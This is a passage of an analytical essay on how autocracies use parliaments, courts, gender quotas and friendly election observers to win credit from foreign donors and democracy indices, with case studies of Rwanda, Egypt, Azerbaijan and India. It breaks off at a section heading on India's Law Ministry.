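Most autocracies have a parliament, and many are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Some also have courts with the formal power to overrule the government. If these institutions are only for show, like Uganda's unenforced anti-corruption laws, a ranking that gives credit for them rewards appearances. Some political scientists think they are, arguing that autocrats adopt them mainly to win legitimacy and aid abroad. Others argue that the institutions help autocrats stay in power. Rwanda's parliament, which has a larger share of women than any other, and Egypt's constitutional court provide evidence for both views.

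### Why autocrats hold elections

The spread of quotas for women in politics is good evidence that foreign opinion matters. More than 100 countries have adopted them, including many where women have low status. Bush (2011), in *International Politics and the Spread of Quotas for Women in Legislatures*, attributes their adoption in developing countries mainly to international influence. Some quotas came with postwar peace operations. Elsewhere, governments, especially those dependent on aid, adopted them to signal a commitment to democracy. According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief on this research, Afghanistan, Azerbaijan and Jordan all have quotas, and in the developing world having a quota is unrelated to how democratic a country is.

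Autocracies that rely heavily on Western aid pass more women's rights reforms than others but avoid electoral reforms that could remove them from power, according to Democracy Paradox's *How Autocrats Instrumentalize Women's Rights* (2023).

Outside pressure can produce elections without much competition. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way followed 35 regimes whose rulers faced real opponents at the polls in the early 1990s but abused the state's power to beat them. They distinguished leverage, a government's vulnerability to Western pressure, from linkage, the density of its ties to the United States and Europe through trade, migration and the media. Most of the regimes with dense ties became democratic, and their abuses between elections attracted attention abroad. If a government was vulnerable but had few ties, its ruler could satisfy Western governments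 with a passable vote, since they objected to a cancelled or blatantly stolen election but paid less attention to biased courts or harassed journalists.

Neither Rwanda nor Egypt was among the 35 regimes. Rwanda, which is poor and has relied heavily on aid, resembles the vulnerable countries with few ties. Egypt has faced less pressure because the United States values it as a security partner.

The rival view starts from the dangers that autocrats face at home. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of them in coups. An autocrat's allies fear that he will gradually take everything for himself, and may try to remove him first because of a rumour. If they meet him regularly in a council or parliament, they can check whether he is keeping to their bargain, which makes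 a pre-emptive coup less likely.

*Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, argues that seats in parliament give opponents outside the ruling circle a salary, some influence over policy and a reason to want the regime to last. Parliament also lets the two sides bargain without street protests. In data from 1946 to 1996, autocrats with fewer such institutions than their situation seemed to require tended to lose power sooner.

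Beatriz Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) explains how elections helped the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed Mexico for seven decades. Regular elections gave ambitious members a turn in office, so they had less reason to rebel. The party learned from the results where its supporters lived, so it could reward loyal districts with public money and withhold it from disloyal ones. It also sought much larger majorities than it needed to govern, because they convinced potential defectors that leaving was hopeless.

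The dates suggest that foreign approval is not the main reason for having a parliament. Most of the period Gandhi and Przeworski studied fell before 1990, when Western donors rarely made aid conditional on democracy, yet many autocrats had legislatures. It is less certain whether those legislatures kept them in power. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky objected in 2014 that autocrats shape institutions to suit their circumstances, so a ruler may have both a parliament and a long reign because he was strong to begin with. Seeking foreign approval and holding on to power are also compatible motives, since a women's quota can both please donors and supply the ruling party with loyal members.

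### Egypt's constitutional court

Courts are a good test of whether institutions are only for show, because judges with the power to bind a government can rule against it. In the 1950s and 1960s Egypt's government nationalised much of the economy. When President Anwar Sadat tried to attract private investment in the 1970s, investors had reason to fear that he or a successor would take their property too, because nobody could hold him to his promise not to.

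Moustafa (2003) argues in *Law versus the State* that Egypt's regime created an independent constitutional court to make its promise to protect property rights believable. The Supreme Constitutional Court, founded in 1979, could strike down laws, and the president could not dismiss its judges. Their rulings included some in favour of owners whose property the state had seized.

Investors could rely on Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court only if its judges were independent, but that independence also let them rule against the government in political cases. Opposition parties, lawyers' associations and human rights groups brought them such cases. Challenges to the electoral law ended two parliaments early, in 1987 and 1990, and in 2000 the court required judges to supervise the voting. Moustafa (2007), in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power*, found that Egypt's opposition activists often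 had the courts on their side, although scholars usually regard courts in autocracies as pawns of the regime.

The judges were more cautious about security and let the government keep trying civilians in military and emergency courts. Moustafa argues that this made the regime more willing to tolerate the judges, since it could send its most threatening opponents to those other courts. Their rulings on elections still eventually went further than the government would accept. The court kept its power to strike down laws, but in 2001 President Hosni Mubarak broke with custom by appointing a chief justice from outside the court, and new judges soon joined the bench.

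Under a later president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the constitutional court sided with the government against other judges. Sisi had agreed to give Saudi Arabia two islands at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba, and administrative courts annulled the agreement. Parliament approved it anyway, according to *This Country Has Laws* (Khalil, 2024). The constitutional court then suspended the administrative courts' rulings and later declared the agreement valid.

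A 2021 law let the court review decisions by foreign courts and international bodies against the Egyptian state. *Ebb of Justice* describes such laws as a way for governments to protect themselves from legal action abroad. The regime created the court to reassure investors, but the court could now help the regime resist an investor who wins a case in another country.

The court's first two decades are strong evidence that such institutions are not just for show, because no government would choose to lose two parliaments for the sake of appearances. It is harder to say how much investment the court attracted, since Egypt was changing its economic policies in the same period. Mubarak's appointments also showed a limit to Moustafa's mechanism. The judges' independence made the promise to investors credible, but the president could still choose the chief justice. A de jure measure based only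 on whether judges may strike down laws would have given Egypt the same score before and after he used that power.

### Rwanda's elections and its women members

Rwanda's 2003 constitution reserves 24 of the 80 seats in the Chamber of Deputies for women. Women held 49 seats after the 2018 election, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's page *Rwanda* now lists them with 51, or 63.75 per cent. They therefore hold 27 of the other 56 seats, or 48 per cent. The quota accounts for only part of Rwanda's record, because the parties, above all the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front, have also nominated many women for the other seats.

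Rwandan voters have little chance to remove the government. Official results gave President Paul Kagame more than 98 per cent of the vote in 2017 and more than 99 per cent in 2024, when the authorities allowed only two challengers and kept two well-known critics, Diane Rwigara and Victoire Ingabire, off the ballot. The government can learn little about where its opponents live from results this lopsided, so Magaloni's argument that elections provide such information fits Rwanda poorly. Her argument that huge majorities discourage defection fits better, because someone thinking of breaking with Kagame can see no sign of support for doing so.

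The constitution also bars the largest party from holding more than half the cabinet posts and requires the president and the speaker of the Chamber of Deputies to come from different parties. Smaller parties, several of which backed Kagame in 2024, therefore have positions to lose if they oppose him, as Gandhi and Przeworski would expect. But the same rules also make Rwanda look pluralist to foreigners, and the rules alone don't show which purpose matters more to the government.

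Women's representation has helped Rwanda's image. The anthropologist Jennie Burnet wrote in 2008 that the government's policies on women gave diplomats in Kigali "liberty to overlook the regime's authoritarianism and human rights abuses". Kagame received awards in 2007 and 2016 for promoting women in politics (Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights*, 2022). In his 2016 acceptance speech, he equated being a champion of gender with being a champion of justice and human rights (*How autocrats use women's rights to boost themselves*, The Business Standard).

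Bjarnegård and Zetterberg call this strategy genderwashing. A ruler promotes equality for women to appear liberal and deflect criticism of his record on democracy. In a later essay, *How Authoritarians Exploit Gender*, they compare it with "genderbashing", in which rulers crack down on women's rights to exploit the public's fears. Autocrats can use either strategy, so a ruler's support for women's rights is a poor sign of how democratic he is.

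A good image did not always protect Rwanda's foreign aid. In 2012, when women already held most of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies, several Western donors suspended or delayed aid because United Nations experts had reported that Rwanda was supporting rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### Experiments on reputation

Diplomats may have had other reasons to overlook Kagame's abuses, such as Rwanda's economic growth. To isolate the effect of women's representation, *Gender Quotas and International Reputation* (Bush and Zetterberg, 2020) surveyed people in Sweden and the United States about a fictional developing country that was an electoral autocracy. Descriptions of the country varied in whether it had a gender quota and how many women sat in its parliament. Respondents then said how democratic they thought the country was and whether they supported giving it aid.

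A higher share of women in parliament increased support for aid among both Americans and Swedes. Having a quota increased it only among Americans, so Swedes seem to have responded more to the share of women than to the quota itself. A higher share of women also made the country seem more democratic to Swedes, but not to Americans. Bush and Zetterberg suggest that Americans may not associate women's representation with democracy, because women then held less than 20 per cent of the seats in Congress and most Americans still considered their own country democratic.

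Ordinary citizens do not hand out aid, so Bush and Zetterberg, with a co-author, ran another experiment on development and democracy professionals. In late 2019, 108 of them took at least part of the survey, 12 per cent of those invited. Just over half were Swedish and about a fifth American. Democracy Paradox describes the result as direct evidence that Western policymakers reward women's rights even in unfree countries.

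Respondents compared six pairs of imaginary countries, choosing the more democratic country in each pair and the one that should receive $50 million a year for education, water and sanitation. All the countries held elections, but respondents were told that they were "not politically free". The researchers randomly varied each country's region, income, level of corruption, treatment of opposition parties, laws on women's economic rights and use of a quota for women. In 2021 they repeated the experiment with more than 1,200 members of the American public.

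Each effect is the difference a characteristic makes to the chance that respondents would choose a country, averaged over the country's other characteristics. Respondents chose between two countries at a time, so the average chance is 50 per cent. If a quota has an effect of 10 percentage points, for instance, respondents chose countries with a quota 55 per cent of the time and those without one 45 per cent of the time.

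| Feature of the imaginary country | Seen as more democratic: professionals | Seen as more democratic: American public | Chosen for aid: professionals | Chosen for aid: American public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law makes it easier for opposition parties to compete | +43 points | +29 | clear increase | +19 |
| New law guarantees women equal rights to property, inheritance and work | +23 | +20 | clear increase, slightly smaller | +15 |
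| 30 per cent of seats reserved for women | +10 | +15 | +1 (no detectable effect) | +10 |

An autocrat would gain the most from allowing more competition, but that is also the reform most likely to make him lose power. Among the professionals, a law on women's economic rights earned about half as much credit for democracy as more competition did, and almost as much support for aid. The quota for women had little effect on the professionals' views, although the public responded to it more strongly.

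Interviews with eight practitioners help explain the difference. Most doubted that quotas in autocracies do much for democracy, because party leaders can nominate loyal women, or their own friends and relatives. They rarely worried that governments would fail to carry out laws on economic rights, although one former American official questioned whether judges would enforce them and whether women could reach the courts. A government may therefore gain more from an economic rights law that donors expect to work than from a quota they distrust.

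Respondents who gave credit for these laws may have had good reason to. Most interviewees thought that democracy meant more than elections and that women need property and income to take an equal part in politics. By that definition, a law that gives women those rights makes a country more democratic, but only if someone enforces it.

The experiment was better at showing which facts impressed professionals than how they would decide about a real country. Donors know much more about Rwanda than six facts, and they have strategic interests there. The professionals who replied may also have cared more about the topic than those who did not. A good impression may also influence some decisions less than others. In another experiment, *Is Gender Diplomacy Effective?*, 1,241 Americans read about the Federal National Council of the United Arab Emirates and saw a photo of either an all-male or a gender-balanced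 council. Seeing the balanced council improved their view of the country, but had a weaker effect on their support for security cooperation with it.

### Whether women gain anyway

A reform can serve an autocrat and still benefit women. Bjarnegård and Donno discuss both possibilities in *Window-Dressing or Window of Opportunity?*. Uganda's 2006–2011 parliament passed laws against female genital mutilation, domestic violence and human trafficking. Vibeke Wang attributes these laws partly to the growing number of women members and their active caucus. Women members of Rwanda's parliament also drafted a law against gender-based violence, which parliament passed in 2008.

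Gretchen Bauer and Jennie Burnet found that women in Rwanda's parliament depended on the ruling party and tended to support the government's bills and avoid contentious issues. In 2009 a parliament with a majority of women passed a labour code that cut maternity leave on full pay from twelve weeks to six. One of the most important gains for Rwandan women, a law giving daughters the right to inherit, dates from 1999, four years before the quota. Women members seem to have made a difference where the government was willing to let them, but to have had much less power than their share of seats suggests.

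### Do the indices notice?

The quota could have earned Rwanda a high place in democracy rankings as well as a good reputation. *Statistics on Women in National Governments Around the World* (Ferrell 2026), a report for the United States Congress, ranks Rwanda first of 181 national legislatures by share of women, at 59.4 per cent. This is lower than the Inter-Parliamentary Union's figure, probably because the report also counts the upper chamber. Women hold at least half the seats in seven other countries.

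V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* covers seven of these eight countries. The institute is a Swedish research group that relies heavily on country experts' judgements. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on the government's power. The table also gives each country's rank for equality, which reflects how evenly political power, rights and resources are spread across social groups.

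| Country where women hold at least half the seats | Liberal democracy score, 2025 | Rank of 179 | Rank for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 0.81 | 7 | 17 |
| Bolivia | 0.35 | 89 | 87 |
| Mexico | 0.22 | 110 | 121 |
| Rwanda | 0.09 | 152 | 112 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 155 | 128 |
| Cuba | 0.06 | 161 | 52 |
| Nicaragua | 0.02 | 175 | 164 |

Four of the seven are among the 28 least democratic countries in the index, while Costa Rica is in the top ten. A large share of women in parliament is almost no guide to whether a country is democratic, and the V-Dem Institute's experts were evidently not misled by it. Rwanda's exact rank is uncertain because many countries have similar scores. A score higher or lower by the institute's standard deviation of 0.02 would put Rwanda anywhere from about 137th to 155th. Even for equality, where one might expect women's representation to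 help most, Rwanda ranks only 112th.

Egypt's famous court has not raised its democracy scores much either. The country scores 0.12 for liberal democracy, ranking 136th, and 0.34 on the part of the index that covers courts, parliamentary oversight and civil liberties, ranking 129th.

De jure measures, which score formal rules, are the easiest to satisfy by creating an institution, whether or not it has any effect. Rwanda would receive full marks for having a quota even if the women in its parliament never changed a bill, and Egypt would receive them for having a constitutional court even if the judges never ruled against the president. Governments can also improve these scores while giving up little power.

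The number of women in parliament, by contrast, is a de facto measure. Rwanda did not game that ranking, because the women do hold the seats. But their presence is not evidence of power or democracy. In 2018, the president of the United Arab Emirates ordered that women should have half the seats in the Federal National Council, which only advises the government. The ranking counts each of those seats the same as a seat in Costa Rica's parliament, which makes laws.

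Expert-coded measures of practice are harder to satisfy this way, because the experts judge whether opponents can win an election and whether the government obeys the courts. A quota may still earn a government some credit from Freedom House, which considers women's representation, but the rest of the assessment can outweigh it. On the Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard, an autocracy that passed the indicator for women's legal rights would still fail overall if it failed the one for personal freedom.

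## Azerbaijan and favourable election observers

Experts who score countries for democracy indices have to judge whether elections are honest, and they can use international observers' reports as part of the evidence. Foreign governments and journalists also use these reports. A ruler who rigs an election can therefore protect his country's reputation by influencing what observers report. The evidence of this is unusually detailed for Azerbaijan, an oil-rich former Soviet republic that Heydar Aliyev governed from 1993 and his son Ilham from 2003.

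### Why rulers invite observers to rigged elections

Hyde (2011), in *Catch Us If You Can*, explains why so many rulers who plan to cheat still invite election observers. The first governments to invite them were democratising and wanted to prove it. The invitation was convincing because observers might catch a government that cheated but posed little risk to an honest one. As democracies gained more aid and other benefits from abroad, leaders with no commitment to democracy began inviting observers too.

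Once most governments invited observers, refusing them looked like an admission of guilt. Beaulieu notes in *International Election Observation* that people often judge countries without observers to be undemocratic before anyone has voted. ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, cites Hyde's example of Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, who risked exposure because a good report could bring foreign aid.

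A simplified calculation, which is not Hyde's own model, shows how large a risk can be worth taking. Suppose a ruler who refuses observers gains nothing. If he invites them, he gains B when they approve the election and loses C when they condemn it, and the chance of condemnation is p. Inviting them pays if:

(1 − p) × B > p × C, or p < B ÷ (B + C)

If a leader gains 10 from approval and loses 5 from condemnation, he should invite observers as long as the chance of condemnation is below two-thirds. This helps to explain why the share of elections with observers kept rising even as observers became better at catching fraud, a trend that the political science website Good Authority describes. Leaders whom Hyde calls "pseudo-democrats" in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* can also reduce the risk by hiding their fraud more carefully, winning over the observers they have to admit, or inviting others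 who are sure to approve.

### Caviar and votes in Strasbourg

Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe in January 2001. The council promotes human rights and democracy and is separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) is made up of members of national parliaments. The assembly sends delegations to observe elections and can suspend a country's voting rights, so its members both judged Azerbaijan's elections and decided whether to penalise the country for a bad one.

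Azerbaijani officials privately called their efforts to win over these members "caviar diplomacy", according to *Caviar Diplomacy* (2012), a report by the think tank European Stability Initiative (ESI). Azerbaijani sources in Strasbourg told ESI that 10 to 12 key friends in the assembly each received at least 0.4 to 0.6 kilograms of caviar at every session, worth about €2,100 to €3,400 per member a year at the prices they quoted. The sources also said that 30 to 40 members visited Azerbaijan in a normal year, some for holidays, and that guests received silk carpets, gold and silver items, and money.

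These sources were anonymous, but ESI says members of the assembly and others corroborated their account. ESI also mentions geopolitical motives and does not claim that everyone who defended Azerbaijan did so for gifts.

Observers from the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), rated 41 per cent of the ballot counts in Azerbaijan's November 2005 parliamentary election "bad" or "very bad". The assembly's two rapporteurs on Azerbaijan, the members responsible for monitoring it, wanted to suspend the country's voting rights, but the assembly rejected this in January 2006 by 100 votes to 67. Some opponents argued that older democracies had needed far more than ten years to develop and that sanctions would backfire. Members could have held these views sincerely, so the vote alone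 is not evidence of bribery.

Later disputes were about the observers' verdicts. Andres Herkel, an Estonian rapporteur, led the assembly's delegation to the 2008 presidential election and agreed a partly critical statement with ODIHR. By his account, members led by the British Liberal Democrat Michael Hancock rebelled. After Herkel threatened to resign, the delegation voted 9 to 7 to keep a joint statement, but the rebels had already secured a reference to "considerable progress". Hancock had praised the electoral commissions by noon on election day, hours before the polls closed.

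In 2009 Azerbaijan's delegation objected to a Norwegian candidate for rapporteur, and the monitoring committee chose a Maltese member instead, by 18 votes to 12. No opposition candidate won a seat in the 2010 parliamentary election. The head of the assembly's mission said the vote had mostly met international standards, but the head of ODIHR's mission, Audrey Glover, said the conditions for a meaningful democratic election had not existed.

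ODIHR's staff were better protected from this pressure. When Albania's government tried to have Glover removed from an earlier mission, ODIHR's director refused. The assembly had also stood by a rapporteur in 2005, when Azerbaijan threatened to bar him from the country. But the assembly's members chose the rapporteurs, so a government with enough allies among them could help decide who monitored its elections.

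### Opposite verdicts in 2013

On 8 October 2013, the day before Azerbaijan's presidential election, the election commission's smartphone app displayed results. Meydan TV's *Urgent* reported that the app gave Ilham Aliyev 72.76 per cent and Jamil Hasanli, the main opposition candidate, 7.4 per cent. The commission apologised and said the app's developer had been running a test for one polling station, according to Fox News' *Azerbaijan declares president's re-election a day before the vote*. The commission also said the test had used data from 2008, but IWPR's *Azerbaijanis Vote, Again and Again* points out that the app listed the 2013 candidates.

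The app was weak evidence that the authorities had fixed the result in advance, though it attracted headlines. CACI Analyst (2013) reports that a news website, The Eurasian, accused Western journalists of overlooking a label on the screenshot that limited the figures to one district. The final result also differed from the app's figures, with Aliyev receiving 84.54 per cent and Hasanli 5.53 per cent.

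Observers at the polling stations had much stronger evidence of fraud. ODIHR's mission began work on 28 August, six weeks before the vote, with 13 experts and 30 long-term observers. On election day, ODIHR and OSCE parliamentarians watched voting at 1,163 of 5,454 polling stations and counting at 105. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Azerbaijan Presidential Election 9 October 2013* (2013) rates 58 per cent of these counts bad or very bad. Observers found clear signs of ballot stuffing at 39 polling stations during voting and 23 more cases during the count. At 15 counts, officials had signed the results form before they knew the results.

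The authorities had also installed web cameras in about 1,000 polling stations. ODIHR's observers rated these stations no differently from the rest, which suggests that the cameras improved the appearance of openness more than the conduct of the vote.

The delegations from PACE and the European Parliament reached the opposite verdict. Their joint statement, *Presidential election in Azerbaijan* (PACE, 2013), described "a free, fair and transparent electoral process" around election day. The delegations added that they had not come "to give lessons or to measure the rate of democratic development". The Moscow Times (2013) reported that journalists from pro-government media drowned out the observers at ODIHR's press conference with shouts that the OSCE was biased.

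The PACE delegation was in Azerbaijan from 7 to 10 October 2013 and split into 18 teams on election day. *Observation of the presidential election in Azerbaijan (9 October 2013)*, the report by the delegation's British chairman (Walter, 2013), acknowledges serious concerns about freedom of expression and says that elections involve more than election day. But it concludes that the result should be seen as reflecting the will of the people.

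The delegation's favourable verdict is hard to explain by what its members happened to see. If each of the 18 teams had watched one count, and their polling stations were typical of those ODIHR visited, about ten teams would have seen a bad count. Some members reported that officials had broken the counting rules, and one constituency received a form, supposedly from a military unit, that gave Aliyev every vote. The delegation called the election free and fair despite knowing of faults in it.

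The OSCE's observers were divided. Michel Voisin, the French parliamentarian who coordinated its short-term observers, publicly endorsed the favourable verdict and complained that ODIHR had left out positive findings. Walter similarly complained that ODIHR's officials had refused to include any of his delegation's observations. The findings from 105 counts would still outweigh anything that politicians with years of experience at elections may have noticed and a standard form missed. ESI's *Disgraced* suggests that this may have been the worst vote count an ODIHR mission had ever observed. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Surprise EP and PACE statement on the presidential election in Azerbaijan* contains a protest by a network of European citizen observers, who also found the two parliamentary delegations' verdict sharply at odds with the evidence.

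### The assembly investigates

ESI had published its allegations in 2012, and called the official reaction disappointing in *The European Swamp (Caviar Diplomacy Part 2)*. The assembly did not approve the mandate for an outside investigation until 25 April 2017. By then, Luca Volontè, a former leader of the assembly's centre-right group, had been accused of receiving large sums from Azerbaijan to influence a vote on political prisoners, according to Agence Europe's *External investigative group tasked with examining allegations of corruption has its mandate*.

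*Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body* (De Sutter, 2018) records that a former president of the European Court of Human Rights led the ten-month inquiry. According to DW's *'Corruptive activities' at heart of Council of Europe* (2018), the investigators reported in April 2018 "strong suspicions" that former members had engaged in corruption, and found that several current and former members had broken the assembly's ethics rules in their work on Azerbaijan. These findings did not establish bribery, but the assembly's own investigators had now confirmed misconduct, after six years in which the case had rested mainly on a think tank's interviews.

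ESI's *Spring cleaning* (2018), a summary of the findings, has entries on several people who observed Azerbaijani elections, including Walter. An entry does not show that a person took money, and a lenient observer may have believed what he said.

The assembly debated the findings on 26 April and adopted a resolution, *Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body* (PACE, 2018). In the debate, the chairman of its left-wing group said that cynical members had "hijacked" the assembly in cooperation with at least one government (UEL Group, *UEL Chair*). The rules committee then took up individual members' cases under the code of conduct and held a hearing in June (Plachta, *Council of Europe Acts on Allegations of Corruption within the Parliamentary Assembly*, 2018).

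### Observers who approve flawed elections

Caviar diplomacy followed the third route, pressing the producer, because it targeted the assembly delegation that issued the verdict. A government can avoid the expense and the risk of scandal by inviting observers who don't need persuading. Inviting them is closer to the fourth route, in which a government attacks an unwelcome measure and promotes a friendlier one.

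Debre and Morgenbesser call such groups "shadow" observers and their use "mock compliance", because the government appears to follow the norm of inviting observers while escaping scrutiny. Using these groups changes both who judges the election and the standard they apply. Debre and Morgenbesser study Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt. They cite a ranking by election researchers that placed the Cambodian and Zimbabwean elections fifth and sixth worst of 73 held in the same year, so observers who approved them are unlikely to have merely overlooked small faults. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia, Rwanda, Uganda and Venezuela, among others, as further countries that have used shadow observers.

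Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020 shows how the two kinds of observer differ. In its 42-page final report, the OSCE concluded that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, issued a 10-page report that called the election competitive, open and free. A mission from GUAM, a smaller regional organisation, said the vote had met the OSCE's own standards.

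To count such missions, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), whose coding of organisations appears in *Supporting Information for “Zombies Ahead”*, looked for international observers at 1,067 national elections held between 2000 and 2020, in all countries except long-established rich democracies, and identified 141 groups. They define low-quality observers as groups neither willing nor able to report fraud. Because willingness and ability are hard to measure directly, they use two substitutes:

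1. whether the group has signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a code of conduct launched at the United Nations in 2005; and
2. whether it usually publishes a final report of at least three pages. (High-quality groups average 43.)

The two tests mostly agree:

| | Number of groups | Failed the test on final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the declaration | 34 | 14 (41 per cent) |
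| Did not sign | 107 | 99 (93 per cent) |

A group that has not signed the declaration is therefore very likely to fall short on reporting too, but a signature is a poor guarantee of quality. Like a de jure measure, it records what a group has promised. The parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community signed and still often leaves serious irregularities out of its first assessments. An organisation that observes only once, on the other hand, may not know about the declaration. Neither the signature test nor the reporting test checks whether a group praised a rigged election.

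Under the first test, low-quality observers attended about 23 per cent of the elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly stable, and by the end of the period the two kinds of observers attended about the same number of elections.

Russia is the main sponsor of alternative election observers. It promoted them in the early 2000s, after the OSCE had criticised post-Soviet elections and protests over fraud had helped bring down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Besides the CIS, the groups include nominally independent organisations with Russian links. One, the Association for Free Research and International Cooperation, has observed elections in Zimbabwe, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Other groups, such as the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, which praised Uganda's 2016 election, have no obvious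 tie to Russia.

Countries with closer ties to Russia are more likely to host low-quality observers. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of hosting them is 42 per cent for a country that exports nothing to Russia and 60 per cent for one that sends a quarter of its exports there. This does not prove that trade with Russia is the cause. A country's level of democracy is a less consistent predictor. Botswana and South Africa have hosted low-quality observers from their own region, so hosting such a group does not prove that a country intends to cheat.

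IFES, an American organisation that supports elections, describes low-quality observation as one way authoritarian governments support each other, along with praising each other for maintaining order.

### Do citizens believe them?

A favourable mission may succeed by casting doubt on critical ones, even if it does not convince everyone. In a survey experiment in Turkey, some people learned only that observers had criticised an election, while others received competing judgements. Those who saw the disagreement thought better of the election and were less supportive of protests against it. Data on real elections show a similar pattern, with less unrest when observers disagree than when they are more uniformly critical.

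Peru's 2000 election illustrates what an incumbent risks when observer missions agree. All three missions that President Alberto Fujimori had invited condemned the vote. Mass protests followed, and he eventually resigned and fled to Japan. This one case cannot show how much the observers contributed to his fall, since Peruvians had many other reasons to be angry with him.

Citizens may also trust an observer group because of where it comes from. In a 2018 study of Tunisia, Bush and Prather found that observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, increased an election's credibility more than observers from the European Union or the United States. Many Tunisians regarded the Arab League as capable and unbiased. A government at risk of protests might therefore benefit more from a regional ally's praise than from the praise of a better-qualified mission.

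These studies concern people in the country holding the election. Much less is known about foreign audiences, although Hyde's explanation depends on the rewards they offer. Donors and diplomats can easily look up which groups publish their methods, so they may be harder to mislead, but some may welcome a favourable report on a government they want to work with.

### Codes and published methods

The more demanding observer groups have tried to make their standards public. By 2024, 54 groups had signed the 2005 declaration, which commits them to public reporting and lets signatories hold one another to account. Many observe the campaign as well as the voting. Some also use parallel vote tabulation, collecting results from a sample of polling stations to check the official total. Merloe (2015), in *Authoritarianism Goes Global*, describes this combination of ethical principles and sound methods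 as a way to counter disinformation about elections.

Better methods have made it harder to dismiss a critical report as opinion. ESI writes that ODIHR made its methods more rigorous in response to attacks from Russia and its allies. In 2013, ODIHR could counter the parliamentarians' general impressions with figures from 105 counts. Observers can also reduce fraud directly. Earlier research comparing polling stations found lower vote shares for incumbents where observers were present.

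The declaration has not kept low-quality observers away, and the share of elections they observe kept growing after 2005. Observers do not have to sign it, and governments decide whom to invite. Good methods also do not remove every bias. *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an analysis of more than 600 elections in 138 countries between 1991 and 2012, which found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan African elections than in elections of the same quality elsewhere.

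Practitioners disagree about how to respond. In *“Zombie” election monitors*, an ACE Project online discussion, one contributor proposed challenging weak groups on their methods and urging them to sign the declaration. Another, Charles Obot, replied that even well-known observers often give their reports to the government without publicising them widely, so voters never learn of the criticism.

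## India's campaign against democracy and rule-of-law indices

India's government set up a permanent programme across much of the civil service to track the organisations that rate the country and to improve its ratings. The programme resembles the committees that governments formed to climb the Doing Business ranking, in which India had just risen. But a government cannot raise its democracy score with a single decree, and officials put much of their effort into disputing the democracy indices.

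Most of the evidence comes from internal government papers that The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, used for a three-part series beginning with *Inside Modi Govt's War Room to Whitewash Global Indices*. The papers record what officials wrote and whom they contacted. The journalists interpret the aim as a whitewash, and some of the papers support that interpretation better than others.

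### The programme and its papers

On 5 February 2020 the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, called for a unit to monitor global indices' findings about the country. Under the resulting programme, Global Indices for Reforms and Growth (GIRG), at least 19 ministries and departments were responsible for monitoring 30 or more indices. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, coordinated the work, and the prime minister's office regularly asked for updates.

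Each ministry broke its index down into parameters and sent each one to the body responsible for that subject. Officials then asked whether the parameter was a number or an opinion, where the index's producer got its data, and whether the government published a figure that could replace it. Ministries could use a shared dashboard to enter the latest or preferred data and add parameters the producer did not use. Officials could also build their own index from parameters they selected.

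Much of this campaign could serve reform. A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that ministries had to find and correct gaps in performance and make sure index producers used India's most recent official data, according to IANS's *Govt follows methodology consistent with global standards to compile key data*. But The Reporters' Collective also quotes senior officials asking ministries to suggest their own parameters for "showcasing India's ranking on global indices is improving", a request that concerned only the rank.

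Two European charities publish the Global Hunger Index, which ranked India 102nd of 117 countries in 2019. India's ministry for women and children complained that the data were out of date and calculated that newer surveys would put India 91st. The complaint was reasonable, although the government's own note described the consistency of one of those surveys as "unclear". The charities replied that the survey had come out in October 2019, after the July deadline they applied to every country.

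The ministry also objected that three of the four indicators concerned children under five, who made up 11.5 per cent of the population. Yet at an internal meeting in November 2020, officials described the rates of child wasting, stunting and mortality as "significantly high". Dropping those indicators would have raised India's rank without reducing hunger, so this request fits the third route, pressing the producer. The charities kept their method and in July 2024 turned down another request to use different data.

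### Inquiries in London

The Law Ministry's Legislative Department received the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of The Economist's publisher. India had fallen in the index from 27th in 2014 to 53rd in 2020. The department wanted to know how the EIU chose its sources and whether it considered information from governments, so the foreign ministry asked India's High Commission in London to find out.

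openDemocracy's *Inside India’s battle to control the democracy narrative* draws on the High Commission's own documents from July 2021. After months of unanswered messages, diplomats got a video call with the EIU's principal economist for Asia. She explained the method but "politely but firmly declined" their offer to supply data or research. The EIU never consulted government agencies, she told them, and sent them its report only afterwards.

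Asking a producer about its method is ordinary diplomacy, and the EIU was not harmed by answering. It is more worrying that the government, according to The Reporters' Collective, tracked down seven researchers in India who had contributed to the index and named them in its files. The published account does not show that officials threatened or even approached them. But a contributor who learns of the list has a reason to soften the next answer or stop contributing, and either would influence the data sources, the second of the four routes.

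openDemocracy reports that in July 2021 officials also persuaded the secretariat of Parliament's upper house to disallow a question about India's position on the Democracy Index. In February 2022 they blocked another, about India's fall to 53rd place, arguing that the government was not responsible for what a foreign body published.

### What the Law Ministry wrote

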